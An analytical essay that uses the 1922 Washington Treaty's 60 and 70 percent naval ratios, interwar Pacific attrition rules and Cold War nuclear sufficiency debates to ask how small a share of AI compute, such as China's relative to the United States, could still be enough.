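# How much is enough? The 60 and 70 percent naval ratios and the question of a sufficient share of AI compute

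## The 1922 naval ratio and the compute behind AI

Between the two world wars, the American and Japanese navies each tried to work out how large Japan's fleet had to be, as a percentage of the American fleet, to defend its own waters. A treaty signed in Washington in February 1922 set Japan's share at 60 percent, but many Japanese officers believed Japan needed 70 percent to be safe. Both sides assumed that a smaller Japanese fleet could hold because the American fleet would lose strength crossing the Pacific to fight it.

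Governments now watch the ratio between countries' compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that artificial intelligence runs on. The United States has several times as much compute as China. The question of whether a state in China's position could have enough with the smaller share is similar in form to the one the naval staffs asked. The naval case is useful because planners answered with numbers, which a war then tested.

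### What the treaty limited

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers had battleship-sized guns but were faster and usually had thinner armour. In 1922 capital ships were the most powerful warships afloat, and most naval officers expected them to decide a war at sea. The treaty limited all other warships except aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons, and barred new ones from carrying guns of more than 8 inches in calibre.

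The United States, Britain and Japan came out of the First World War as the only major naval powers. The Americans and the Japanese continued the large building programmes they had begun during the war, and Britain had to try to match them. According to Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, this race was the immediate reason the United States invited other powers to a conference. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed at the conference that the three powers stop building capital ships for ten years, scrap the ones under construction and fix their total tonnages in the ratio 10:10:6.

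Article IV of the treaty, whose text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), converted that proposal into ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 tons for Japan. The ratio is usually called 5:5:3, and it put Japan's ceiling at 60 percent of the American one. France and Italy, which also signed, got 175,000 tons each, a third of the American ceiling. These figures are in standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. Aircraft carriers had separate ceilings of 135,000 tons for the United States and 81,000 for Japan, which is again 60 percent.

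The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. At that size, the American ceiling allowed fifteen ships and the Japanese ceiling nine. The limits on individual ships made the ratio more meaningful, because without them a navy could have used its tonnage on a few much larger ships with heavier guns, and a ton on one side might no longer have been worth a ton on the other.

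These ceilings applied to the fleet each power would have after replacing its old ships. In the meantime, each could keep the ships that the treaty listed by name.

| | Capital ships kept at signing | Their tonnage | Tonnage after agreed substitutions | Ceiling for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,850 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 558,950 | 525,000 |
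| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

The substitutions let the Americans finish two modern battleships and scrap two old ones, and let the British build two new ships and scrap four. After the American changes, Japan's actual ratio to the United States would be about 57 percent by tonnage, or 56 percent by number of ships. It would reach 60 percent only as the old fleets wore out.

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The 60 percent ratio therefore covered only part of each navy, though most officers thought that part was decisive.

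### The Pacific and the two navies' tasks

The 60 and 70 percent ratios make sense only in light of the distances across the Pacific. Hawaii is about 2,100 nautical miles from San Francisco (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). Guam, a small American island in the Marianas, is another 3,300 from Hawaii, and Manila, the capital of the Philippines, is 1,500 beyond Guam. An American fleet that took this route had to cover about 6,900 nautical miles. At ten knots, a reasonable speed for battleships that had to stay with their supply ships, the voyage would take about four weeks without a stop.

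A Japanese fleet leaving Yokohama, near Tokyo, had to sail about 1,750 nautical miles to reach Manila and 1,350 to reach Guam. Japan also held Formosa, now Taiwan, whose southern tip is about 200 nautical miles from the northern Philippines. Since the First World War it had held most of Germany's former islands in the central Pacific: the Marshalls, the Carolines and all of the Marianas except Guam. These islands lay on or near the American route west of Hawaii.

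The United States had taken the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898, and the Philippines were hard to defend from across an ocean. The Americans had no dockyard west of Hawaii that could hold their largest battleships, and Article XIX of the treaty barred them from building one at Guam or in the Philippines.

American planners gave each possible enemy a colour, and Japan's was orange. War Plan Orange was a series of plans for war with Japan that the army and navy worked on from before the First World War until the late 1930s. The planners assumed that Japan would begin by attacking the Philippines. The garrison there would try to hold the entrance to Manila Bay while the fleet gathered in the eastern Pacific and fought its way across. The fleet would relieve the islands, or retake them if it arrived too late, then defeat the Japanese fleet and cut off Japan's seaborne trade until Japan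 gave in. Planners argued for years over how fast the fleet should cross, but they kept the aim of crossing.

The Japanese navy had to stop that fleet somewhere in the western Pacific and did not need to reach California. A battle that left both fleets too damaged to continue would have been enough for Japan, because the Americans would have failed to relieve Manila. This difference in tasks made a ratio below 100 percent thinkable. 1914-1918-online notes that each navy saw the other as its most likely enemy, and that the Japanese figure of 70 percent assumed a war fought mainly in the western Pacific. The American navy's assessment was much the same, which is why the American delegation held out for a lower number.

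Japan's task was not purely defensive. The waters it covered included the approaches to the Philippines, an American possession, and to China, where Japan had ambitions. A Japanese fleet strong enough to keep the Americans out of the western Pacific was also strong enough to cover an invasion of the Philippines. A ratio that gave Japan enough ships for its task would therefore leave the United States with too few to carry out War Plan Orange.

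### Compute, training and inference

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, writes in its overview *AI chips* that the chips are used to train models and to run them.

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets those numbers. The developer gives the model text, images or practice tasks, measures how far its output falls short, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the cycle a vast number of times. Training a leading model can require tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Developers also use compute for experiments, many of them unsuccessful, to decide what is worth training on a large scale.

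Inference means running a model after training. Every answer to a user takes some compute, and so does every step of an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself. Copying a finished model takes almost no compute, but running ten thousand copies takes about ten times as much compute as running one thousand.

Having less compute therefore limits a developer in two ways. A developer with a tenth of another's compute and equally good methods could in principle train the same model, but training would take ten times as long. It could then run only a tenth as many copies at once.

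Chips differ in computing power, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents, much as the treaty measured fleets in tons. The unit is named after an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs on the order of a thousand trillion operations per second. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

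The H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit. It is usually based on a chip's rated speed, which can differ from its speed in real work, and inference also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute, by the usual measure, grew 2.6-fold. Two states with the same number of H100-equivalents might therefore be able to run noticeably different numbers of agents.

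### How the United States and China divide it

A warship belongs to one navy, and the treaty could list it by name. A chip is harder to assign to a state. An American company may own it, keep it in a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese customer. The chip would then count as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. These counts can differ widely in practice, because most developers of leading models do not own the chips they use to train and run them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies.

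Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the most recent estimate, counts compute by location and draws on customs records. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10 percent was in China, including Chinese-made chips. Expressed as a naval ratio, China's share is about 14 percent of the United States' share.

Counting chips instead of computing power would overstate China's share. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute. These figures imply that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls, the American rules on which chips companies may sell to China.

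China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 percent. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. The ratio of Chinese to American compute was therefore 7 percent at most, since other American firms also own chips.

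But this count leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, which matter to China in particular. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Adding them would raise China's share of the world total from just over 5 percent to about 8 percent. Chinese companies also rent compute in foreign data centres, which American export rules still generally permitted in April 2026, according to Epoch AI, but none of these counts includes a figure for it.

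Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses an American advantage of nine to one, a ratio of 11 percent. Because the smuggling estimate is so uncertain, the evidence allows little more precision than a range of roughly 7 to 14 percent.

The trend in each country's share of AI compute is clearer than the current level. 何 reports that 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, more than its average since 2022. The share that Chinese companies own has fallen over time. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A country that stops buying chips also falls behind faster than one that stopped building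 battleships. A battleship served for twenty years or more, but at the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, if a country bought no new chips while its rival kept pace with the world, its ratio to that rival would fall by more than half in twelve months.

The ratio in AI compute results from what companies buy, what factories can make and what Washington lets them export, not from a treaty. The Japanese navy specified the enemy, the waters and the battle its smaller share was for, but no general staff has written down what a smaller share of compute is for. A fleet 10 percent the size of the American one would have had no hope of stopping it off the Philippines. With compute, it is less clear what the country with the smaller share has to stop, or whether distance weakens an attacker. Does a smaller share of compute leave a country safe, and does that depend on passing a threshold, either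 a ratio or a fixed amount?

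## What it means to have enough

Whether a force is enough depends on its task, its opponent and the acceptable risk of failure, and a claim that leaves any of these out can't be checked. A Japanese fleet 60 percent the size of the American one might have had a good chance of stopping the Americans near the Philippines but a poor chance of defeating them near Hawaii. If Britain had joined the United States, the same fleet would have faced opponents with more than three times its tonnage.

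Let x be a state's own strength and y its opponent's. Together they determine the state's chance of carrying out its task. For a given y, the sufficient strength is the smallest x that raises this chance to the level the state has chosen, say 80 percent, and strength beyond that adds little.

Parity means having the same strength as an opponent, and superiority means having more. Both terms compare two forces without regard to what either has to do. A force at parity may be far too small to attack across an ocean, while one well below parity may be more than enough to guard the home coast.

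Deterrence is a task, so it belongs under the other part of the definition. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes deterrence as discouraging another state's leaders from acting by making them fear retaliation or doubt that they would succeed. The report contrasts this with compellence, which means forcing an opponent to start or stop doing something. A force large enough to deter may be too small to compel.

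### Three kinds of enough

For some tasks, enough is an absolute amount that stays the same even if an opponent doubles its strength. A health service that needs 5,000 chips to run a diagnostic model for all its patients still needs 5,000 however many a rival country owns.

For other tasks, success depends on the ratio between the two sides, so when a rival's amount doubles, the sufficient amount doubles too. The interwar naval staffs thought about battle this way, so they argued over percentages. A fleet below the required ratio would probably lose, and a fleet well above it would gain little from more ships.

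There may also be contests in which no share is enough, because each gain in relative share brings as much added security or power as the last. The General Board of the US Navy, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy's civilian head, took this view of national standing in 1920. "A nation must advance or retrocede in world position," it wrote, as quoted in the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A government that believes this has no reason to stop at 60 percent of its rival's strength, at parity or at double.

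The same weapons can serve more than one kind of task. American planning for nuclear war in the 1960s shows how much what counts as enough depends on the task.

### Assured destruction and strategic sufficiency

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted a force that could survive a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy so much of the Soviet Union that no Soviet leader would order such an attack. His department called this capability assured destruction. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, officials judged that destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry would be enough.

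McNamara's analysts then worked out how many warheads that would take. One hundred warheads of one megaton each, delivered after a Soviet attack, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The second hundred added only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage, because the first hundred had already destroyed the largest cities. At 200 warheads the force met both parts of the criterion, and beyond that the returns diminished sharply.

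This calculation does not include the size of the Soviet arsenal. In a paper on American plans for striking an opponent's nuclear weapons, Leitenberg (2026) explains that cities and factories cannot move, so the list of targets is "more or less a constant" even if the opponent doubles its missiles.

But the 200 warheads have to survive the first attack, and as Leitenberg also notes, the opponent can affect how many do. If one American warhead in five survived and reached its target, the United States would need 1,000 to deliver 200. If better Soviet missiles cut that to one in ten, it would need 2,000. So although the number of warheads it needs to deliver is absolute, the number it needs to build depends partly on Soviet forces. Submarines and buried silos reduce this dependence by letting more of the force survive. Jervis argues that a state can cancel out its opponent's spending on a disarming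 first strike by spending much less on protecting its own weapons.

The actual American force was far larger than 200 warheads. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. The alert force was more than five times what he said this task required. Part of the excess was insurance against a surprise attack, and part was political. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a number Congress would find large enough, and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary (quoted in the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

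The criterion was also a matter of judgement. McNamara at first set it at destroying 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, according to Arms Control Wonk. Two hundred delivered warheads would have met the industrial part of that standard but not the population part. Officials could see from the damage curve where extra warheads stopped achieving much, but not how much destruction would deter a Soviet leader.

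McNamara's department also considered a second task, keeping American deaths very low in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, however the Soviet Union changed its forces in response. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara rejected this aim as very expensive and probably infeasible. His analysts had found that a nuclear war would kill very large numbers of people on both sides whether the United States defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52 cities against missiles. For this task, the sufficient amount does depend on the opponent, because the United States would need more defences or more strikes on Soviet launchers for each warhead the Soviet Union added.

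Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, adopted the term "strategic sufficiency". His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, recommended four criteria for it from a staff paper, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969). Nixon approved them for planning purposes, pending further studies, and the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) sent them to the agencies on 24 June. The United States was to:

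- have high confidence that it could retaliate strongly enough to deter an all-out surprise attack on its strategic forces;
- give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis;
- prevent the Soviet Union from being able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in a nuclear war than it would suffer;
- deploy defences that would keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

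The requirement to retaliate is McNamara's absolute standard without the numbers. The requirement about deaths and damage compares the two sides. If the Soviet Union had gained the ability to kill twice as many Americans, the United States would have failed that requirement even with a retaliatory force as strong as before. Nixon's "sufficiency" therefore included rough parity in the harm each side could do.

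### Whether superiority helps once both sides have enough

Jervis held that nuclear superiority was of little use against an opponent that could retaliate. In his 1978 article he argued that a state with a secure retaliatory force has no purely military reason to react quickly when the other side builds more. His later book, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, attacked American policy for ignoring this. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig titled his 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, and a roundtable on it at H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly review forum, describes it as a direct counter to Jervis.

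Kroenig (2013) accepts that both sides may be able to retaliate, but argues that superiority still reduces what a state expects to lose in a nuclear war. The state can therefore run a greater risk in a crisis, which makes the other side more likely to give way. Suppose a leader gains 1 by standing firm and winning, gets 0 by backing down and loses 9 if war breaks out. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as the chance of war is below 10 percent, or 1 divided by 1 plus 9. An opponent who would lose 19 in a war should back down once the chance passes 5 percent, and so reaches its limit first as the danger rises.

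How far this holds depends on whether a larger arsenal makes the two losses different. McNamara's figures suggest that it does little to raise the opponent's loss, since the damage curve is nearly flat after a few hundred warheads. It could still lower a state's own loss if the extra weapons could destroy much of the opponent's force before it was launched. McNamara thought this infeasible, but better sensors and more accurate missiles might have made it feasible since.

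The historical evidence is mixed, and Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical results as conflicting. Using a standard dataset of international crises, Kroenig found that states with a nuclear advantage over their opponents were more likely to win. In the same journal issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to make successful compellent threats. Kroenig's study measured the effect of having more nuclear weapons than an opponent, while theirs measured the effect of having any. Kroenig replied that their data produced bizarre results, since weaker states were better at coercion in some of their models. He rejected one possible explanation, that weak states make threats only when the odds favour them.

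Preble and Ruiz object to treating crises as interchangeable data points. They studied the records of four episodes that supporters of superiority often cite, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and concluded that the decision-makers saw their advantage as irrelevant at best and sometimes as a source of dangerous pressure. They argue that weapons beyond the number needed for assured retaliation add no security and prompt the other side to build more. Nuclear crises are few and each has many possible causes, so neither the statistics nor the case studies can settle the matter. The case for a threshold is much stronger for deterring an attack on one's own territory than for winning disputes.

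Policymakers have moved towards wanting more. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by the US Congress, whose twelve members included Kroenig, concluded that the country needed a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". Its main reason was that the United States now had to deter China as well as Russia. A second opponent adds targets, so even an absolute standard of how much is enough rises.

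### The offence-defence balance

When enough is a ratio, its size depends on how much harder it is to attack than to defend. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) measures this by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $100 billion and an attacker would need $150 billion to break through, the balance is 1.5, and the defender can hold with two-thirds of the attacker's spending. If a ton of warship cost both navies the same, a defence that held with 60 percent of the attacker's tonnage would imply a balance of about 1.7, and one that needed 70 percent would imply about 1.4.

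Critics said nobody could measure the offense-defense balance, and Glaser and Kaufmann reply that this exaggerates the difficulty. The balance is still hard to measure before a war. Jervis points out that most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly in 1914 and defenders to hold in 1939, and were wrong both times.

Jervis argues that geography and technology are the two main influences on the balance. An ocean or a mountain range helps the defender, because it can use every soldier it brings to the barrier while the attacker can send only a few across at a time. He writes that if all states were self-sufficient islands, a small army and modest shore defences would protect most of them.

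The balance also determines whether two cautious states can stop arming. Suppose each state can offset every dollar the other spends on forces with 50 cents of its own. If one adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, until they stop at totals of about $133 million and $67 million. If offsetting a dollar took $1.50 instead, each addition would be larger than the last, going from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and upward without end. No amount would then be enough for either state, even if both wanted only to be safe. Jervis called the underlying problem the security dilemma, meaning that many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less secure.

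*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are then enough to keep the peace. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again, so they do worst at an intermediate balance between attack and defence.

### When both sides can have enough at once

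A ratio that satisfies the weaker side may leave the stronger side unable to do what it considers essential. Let d be the lowest ratio at which the weaker side can defend itself, and a the highest at which the stronger side can still carry out its essential task. Both sides have enough if the ratio lies between d and a, which is possible only if d is no greater than a.

Suppose two island states face each other across an ocean, and each wants only to keep the other off its shores. An attacker crossing the ocean needs one and a half times the defender's strength. The weaker state can then defend itself with 67 percent of the stronger state's strength, so d is 67 percent. The stronger state is safe until its rival becomes one and a half times as strong as it is, so a is 150 percent. Any ratio from 67 percent up to parity gives both of them enough. If an attacker needed only four-fifths of the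 defender's strength, d would be 125 percent and a would be 80 percent, and no ratio would work. When each side has only its own home to protect, whether both can have enough therefore depends on whether defence has the advantage.

If the stronger state has a possession close to the weaker one's home, as the United States had in the Philippines, a single battle in those waters decides whether each state succeeds at its task. If the weaker side has a 60 percent chance of holding, the stronger side has a 40 percent chance of getting through, so no ratio can give both a better than even chance. At the ratios the two navies preferred, a was 60 percent and d was 70 percent, so the test failed by ten points.

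Jervis nevertheless counts the Washington treaty as an ambitious and, for a time, successful attempt at mutual security. Japan's fleet was too small to beat the Americans anywhere but close to home, and the ban on new American bases in the western Pacific made an attack on Japan harder. Japan could still take the Philippines, but the effort might leave it open to a counterattack. The treaty therefore gave both sides enough only if the United States could accept losing the Philippines, at least for a while, and some American officers did want to give them up. Without the Philippines to defend, the American fleet had only to protect Hawaii and the west coast, and a dangerous Japanese ratio would have been far above 60 percent. Whether the same fleets passed the test could thus depend on what Washington considered essential.

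Other states had similar trouble. Before the First World War, Britain insisted on a stronger fleet than Germany's because a German victory at sea would have opened the way to invasion. But a British fleet that strong could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade whenever the two countries quarrelled. After the war, France promised to protect allies in eastern Europe, which it could do only by attacking Germany. Jervis describes a balance that might have satisfied both countries, in which France could defeat a Germany busy fighting in the east but not one free to use its whole army for defence. He thought this balance very hard to achieve, largely because states usually calculate conservatively. If d is 67 percent and a is 80 percent, the two sides can agree on a ratio in between. But if each side adds a safety margin of ten points, the weaker one demands at least 77 percent, the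 stronger one allows no more than 70, and they can't agree.

Most of this difficulty disappears for tasks with an absolute standard. If two nuclear states each need 200 warheads that can survive an attack and reach their targets, a state with 300 such warheads and a state with 3,000 both have enough. The first state has 10 percent as many as the second, which is close to China's present ratio to the United States in compute.

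## Why 60 or 70 percent: distance, attrition and the arithmetic of battle

To express "enough" as a ratio, the naval staffs had to estimate how much strength the American fleet would lose on its way across the Pacific and how large an advantage it would still need to win. Nobody could measure either in peacetime, so officers on both sides used rules of thumb.

### How an ocean crossing weakens a fleet

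A fleet began to lose strength as soon as it left its dockyards. Some battleships could cross the Pacific on the fuel they carried, but the destroyers that protected them could not. A fleet that arrived with its tanks half empty could not steam at high speed for long, or get home. The fleet therefore had to bring tankers or coal ships, which were slow and also needed protection.

Weed and barnacles also grew on the hulls, especially in warm water, and a few months of growth could slow a battleship by a knot or more. The crew could not scrape the bottom at sea because that took a dry dock, a basin that workers could pump empty around the ship. Boilers and engines wore out too, and the crews grew tired.

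Docks mattered even more after a battle. Suppose shells had damaged an American and a Japanese battleship near Guam, and each could make only eight knots. The Japanese ship would reach Yokohama in about 7 days, while the American ship would need about 17 to reach Hawaii, with enemy submarines along the way. The Americans could therefore lose a ship to damage that would put a Japanese ship out of action for only a few months.

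The Japanese could also attack during the crossing. Submarines and torpedo boats could do harm even if they sank few ships, because a fleet that expected them had to zigzag and keep its crews at their guns through the night.

Some of these losses grew with distance and others with time at sea. The lack of a dock might cause no loss until an enemy first hit a ship.

### Tsushima and the plan of attrition

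The Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05 gave the Japanese navy its model of a fleet that arrives worn out. In October 1904 Russia sent its Baltic Fleet to the Far East, a voyage of about 18,000 nautical miles that took more than seven months. Russia had no bases on the route, and Britain, Japan's ally, would not open its ports to the fleet. The ships took on coal from hired German vessels in open anchorages and stacked it on deck, because their captains could not count on the next delivery. They lay off Madagascar for more than two months while weed grew on their hulls. When they reached Japanese waters, their battle line could make about 9 knots, against about 15 for the Japanese.

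The Japanese commander, Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, waited with his whole fleet at Chinhae Bay in southern Korea, a few hours' steaming from the Tsushima Strait. In *日本海海戦*, a study of his decision to wait there, 夏井 (2024) notes that even the navy's confidential official history gives no reason for it. The position let Tōgō's crews practise gunnery close to home while the Russians were still at sea. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American historian of sea power, wrote in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute that the Japanese owed their advantage to this position rather than to their higher speed.

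Akiyama Saneyuki, a commander on Tōgō's staff, planned the battle. In a study of Akiyama for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Mark Peattie describes a plan in seven stages. Destroyers and torpedo boats would attack the Russians south of the strait in the first two stages, and the main fleets would meet in the third. Torpedo craft would then attack again by night. In the last stage the Japanese would drive the survivors towards the mines they had already laid across the harbour mouth at Vladivostok, the Russian base.

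The early torpedo attacks never took place. According to JACAR's *The “Skirmishing” Ahead of the Battle of Tsushima* (2025), a newsletter article from a Japanese historical archive, a patrol ship did not find the Russians until the early hours of 27 May 1905, when they were already heading for the strait. The main fleets fought that afternoon. Torpedo craft attacked for three hours after dark, and the rest of the Russian fleet surrendered the next morning, so the Japanese did not need the last three stages. Russia lost all eight of its battleships and nearly 5,000 men, while Japan lost three torpedo boats and about 110 men.

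The Japanese navy took the victory as proof of Akiyama's method, and the plan became its basic plan for a war with the United States. Tsushima was weak evidence for such a plan. A fleet with 60 or 70 percent of its opponent's strength needs to wear the opponent down before the main battle, and Tōgō had won without doing so. His battle line was not clearly weaker either, since it had eight armoured cruisers as well as four battleships against Russia's eight battleships. *Weight of Shell Must Tell* (MacKay, Price and Wood, 2016) points out that the American naval officer Bradley Fiske attributed the victory mainly to better training and gunnery. We cannot tell from the battle how much of the Russian fleet's weakness came from the voyage and how much existed before it left the Baltic.

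Akiyama preferred attrition for reasons that did not depend on Tsushima. He doubted that either the Japanese or the American navy could annihilate the other. He had also read medieval Japanese treatises on sea fighting and took from them the idea that breaking an enemy's will mattered more than sinking his ships. By 1912 he wanted at least three torpedo squadrons of 16 vessels each, which he thought could hit as hard at night as battleships could by day. He expected submarines to make the torpedo even more dangerous.

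After his death in 1918, other officers extended the plan. Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa wanted submarines to start attacking the Americans in the central Pacific. By the late 1930s the navy hoped that submarines would cut the approaching fleet by about a tenth and aircraft by another tenth, before cruisers and destroyers attacked it by night and the battleships finished it off. As weapons gained range, the navy also moved the expected site of the main battle from the Ryukyu Islands, south of Japan, to the waters between the Bonin and Mariana Islands. This change gave the submarines and aircraft more room, but it also shortened the Americans' voyage from Hawaii.

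### Ten percent per thousand miles

Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* describes a rule American officers used, that each 1,000 nautical miles between a force and its main base reduced the force's effectiveness by 10 percent. The rule covered poor maintenance, fouled hulls, low morale and enemy attacks on the way.

At 3,000 miles, an American fleet that set out with a strength of 10 would fight with a strength of 7. A Japanese fleet at 70 percent of the original American strength would meet it on equal terms, but one at 60 percent would leave the Americans with an advantage of 7 to 6, or about 17 percent. Zimm writes that the Americans considered even this margin barely adequate.

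The result depends heavily on where the battle takes place. The figure of 3,000 miles makes sense if the American fleet's main base is Hawaii and the Japanese offer battle a little short of Guam. Under the navy's rule, the 60 percent ratio would leave the Americans stronger there. But the fleet's task was to relieve Manila, 4,800 miles from Hawaii by way of Guam. If it sailed there directly, the rule would leave it with a strength of 5.2, less than the Japanese fleet's 6. If the distance is counted from San Francisco, 6,900 miles from Manila, its strength would be only 3.1.

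With a full dockyard at Guam, only the last 1,500 miles would have weakened the American fleet, and a fleet of 10 would have reached Manila with a strength of 8.5. Japan would then have needed 85 percent of American strength to meet it on equal terms. This is why the treaty's ban on new American bases at Guam and in the Philippines mattered so much to Japan. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, demanded the ban to make up for a ratio his strategists thought too low.

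The rule was also vague about how to add up the losses. If each 1,000 miles costs 10 percent of the original strength, a fleet of 100 falls to 90, 80 and 70. If each 1,000 miles costs 10 percent of what is left, it falls to 90, 81 and 72.9. Zimm notes that officers never settled the point but seem to have favoured the simple subtraction. At 3,000 miles the two methods differ by less than 3 points, but the gap widens with distance. The fleets would be equal at these distances:

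| Japanese fleet as a percentage of the American | Loss subtracted from original strength | Loss compounded |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,000 miles | about 4,850 miles |
| 70 | 3,000 miles | about 3,400 miles |

With compounding, the Americans would reach Manila from Hawaii with 60.3 percent of their strength, almost exactly the strength the treaty allowed Japan. Zimm gives the odds of 7 to 7 and 7 to 6. The compounded figures, and those for Manila and Guam, apply the same rule to other cases and do not come from either navy's papers.

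The Russian voyage of 1904-05 suggests that the rule could only have been a rough guide for distances like those between Hawaii and the western Pacific. If each loss is subtracted from the original strength, the Baltic Fleet would have had nothing left after 10,000 miles, with 8,000 still to go. If the losses compound, it would have arrived with 15 percent of its strength. Zimm reports no measurements to support the rule.

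### The 50 percent rule

In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada explains that the Japanese navy expected an attacking fleet to need at least 50 percent more strength than the defender. By that reasoning, Japan needed at least 67 percent of American strength.

With a Japanese fleet at 70 percent of American strength, the Americans would have 43 percent more than Japan, a little less than the 50 percent advantage the rule required. At 60 percent they would have 67 percent more, which was comfortably enough. If the rule was right, those ten points separated a defence that should hold from one that should fail. The break-even ratio was about 67 percent, so asking for 70 gave Japan a margin of about three points.

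The two navies' rules fit together well. An American fleet 50 percent larger than the Japanese one would still be 5 percent stronger after losing 30 percent of its strength on a voyage of 3,000 miles. The 50 percent rule therefore already allows for the distance, or for some other disadvantage of about the same size. Taking 30 percent off the American fleet and still requiring it to arrive 50 percent stronger than the defender would count the distance twice.

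The 70 percent figure was at least fourteen years old when the treaty powers met in November 1921. According to Asada, the need for that ratio had become one of the navy's basic guidelines by 1907, when the government approved its first Imperial National Defence Policy. Writers on the Japanese navy often credit the figure to Akiyama and Satō Tetsutarō, who taught together at the Naval Staff College after the war with Russia. Asada names neither man as the author in his account of the guideline, but both supplied ideas behind it.

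Satō supplied the strategy. *佐藤鐵太郎の海洋国家論* (渡辺 2025) quotes a book he finished in 1902, which urged Japan to avoid conquests on the Asian mainland and use its natural position to build lasting strength at sea. In a longer book of 1908, Satō argued that Japan should measure its fleet against the single power that could bring the most force against Japan, whether or not that power was hostile. By then this meant the United States. Akiyama supplied the method of fighting, which was to wear down an enemy fleet on its way to Japan. He also introduced tabletop war games modelled on American ones, and the navy's games and manoeuvres later strengthened its belief in the 70 percent ratio.

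Japanese intelligence seemed to confirm the rule. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a secret American plan for an offensive across the Pacific, and the Japanese staff gathered from such reports that the Americans also thought they needed a three-to-two superiority. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, Japan's chief naval expert at the Washington conference, later said that the two navies' studies agreed exactly. He thought this natural, since staffs with the same premises and sound data should reach the same answer. But the agreement shows only that the two navies shared a premise. Officers in both had read Mahan, and neither navy had fought a fleet battle on the far side of an ocean.

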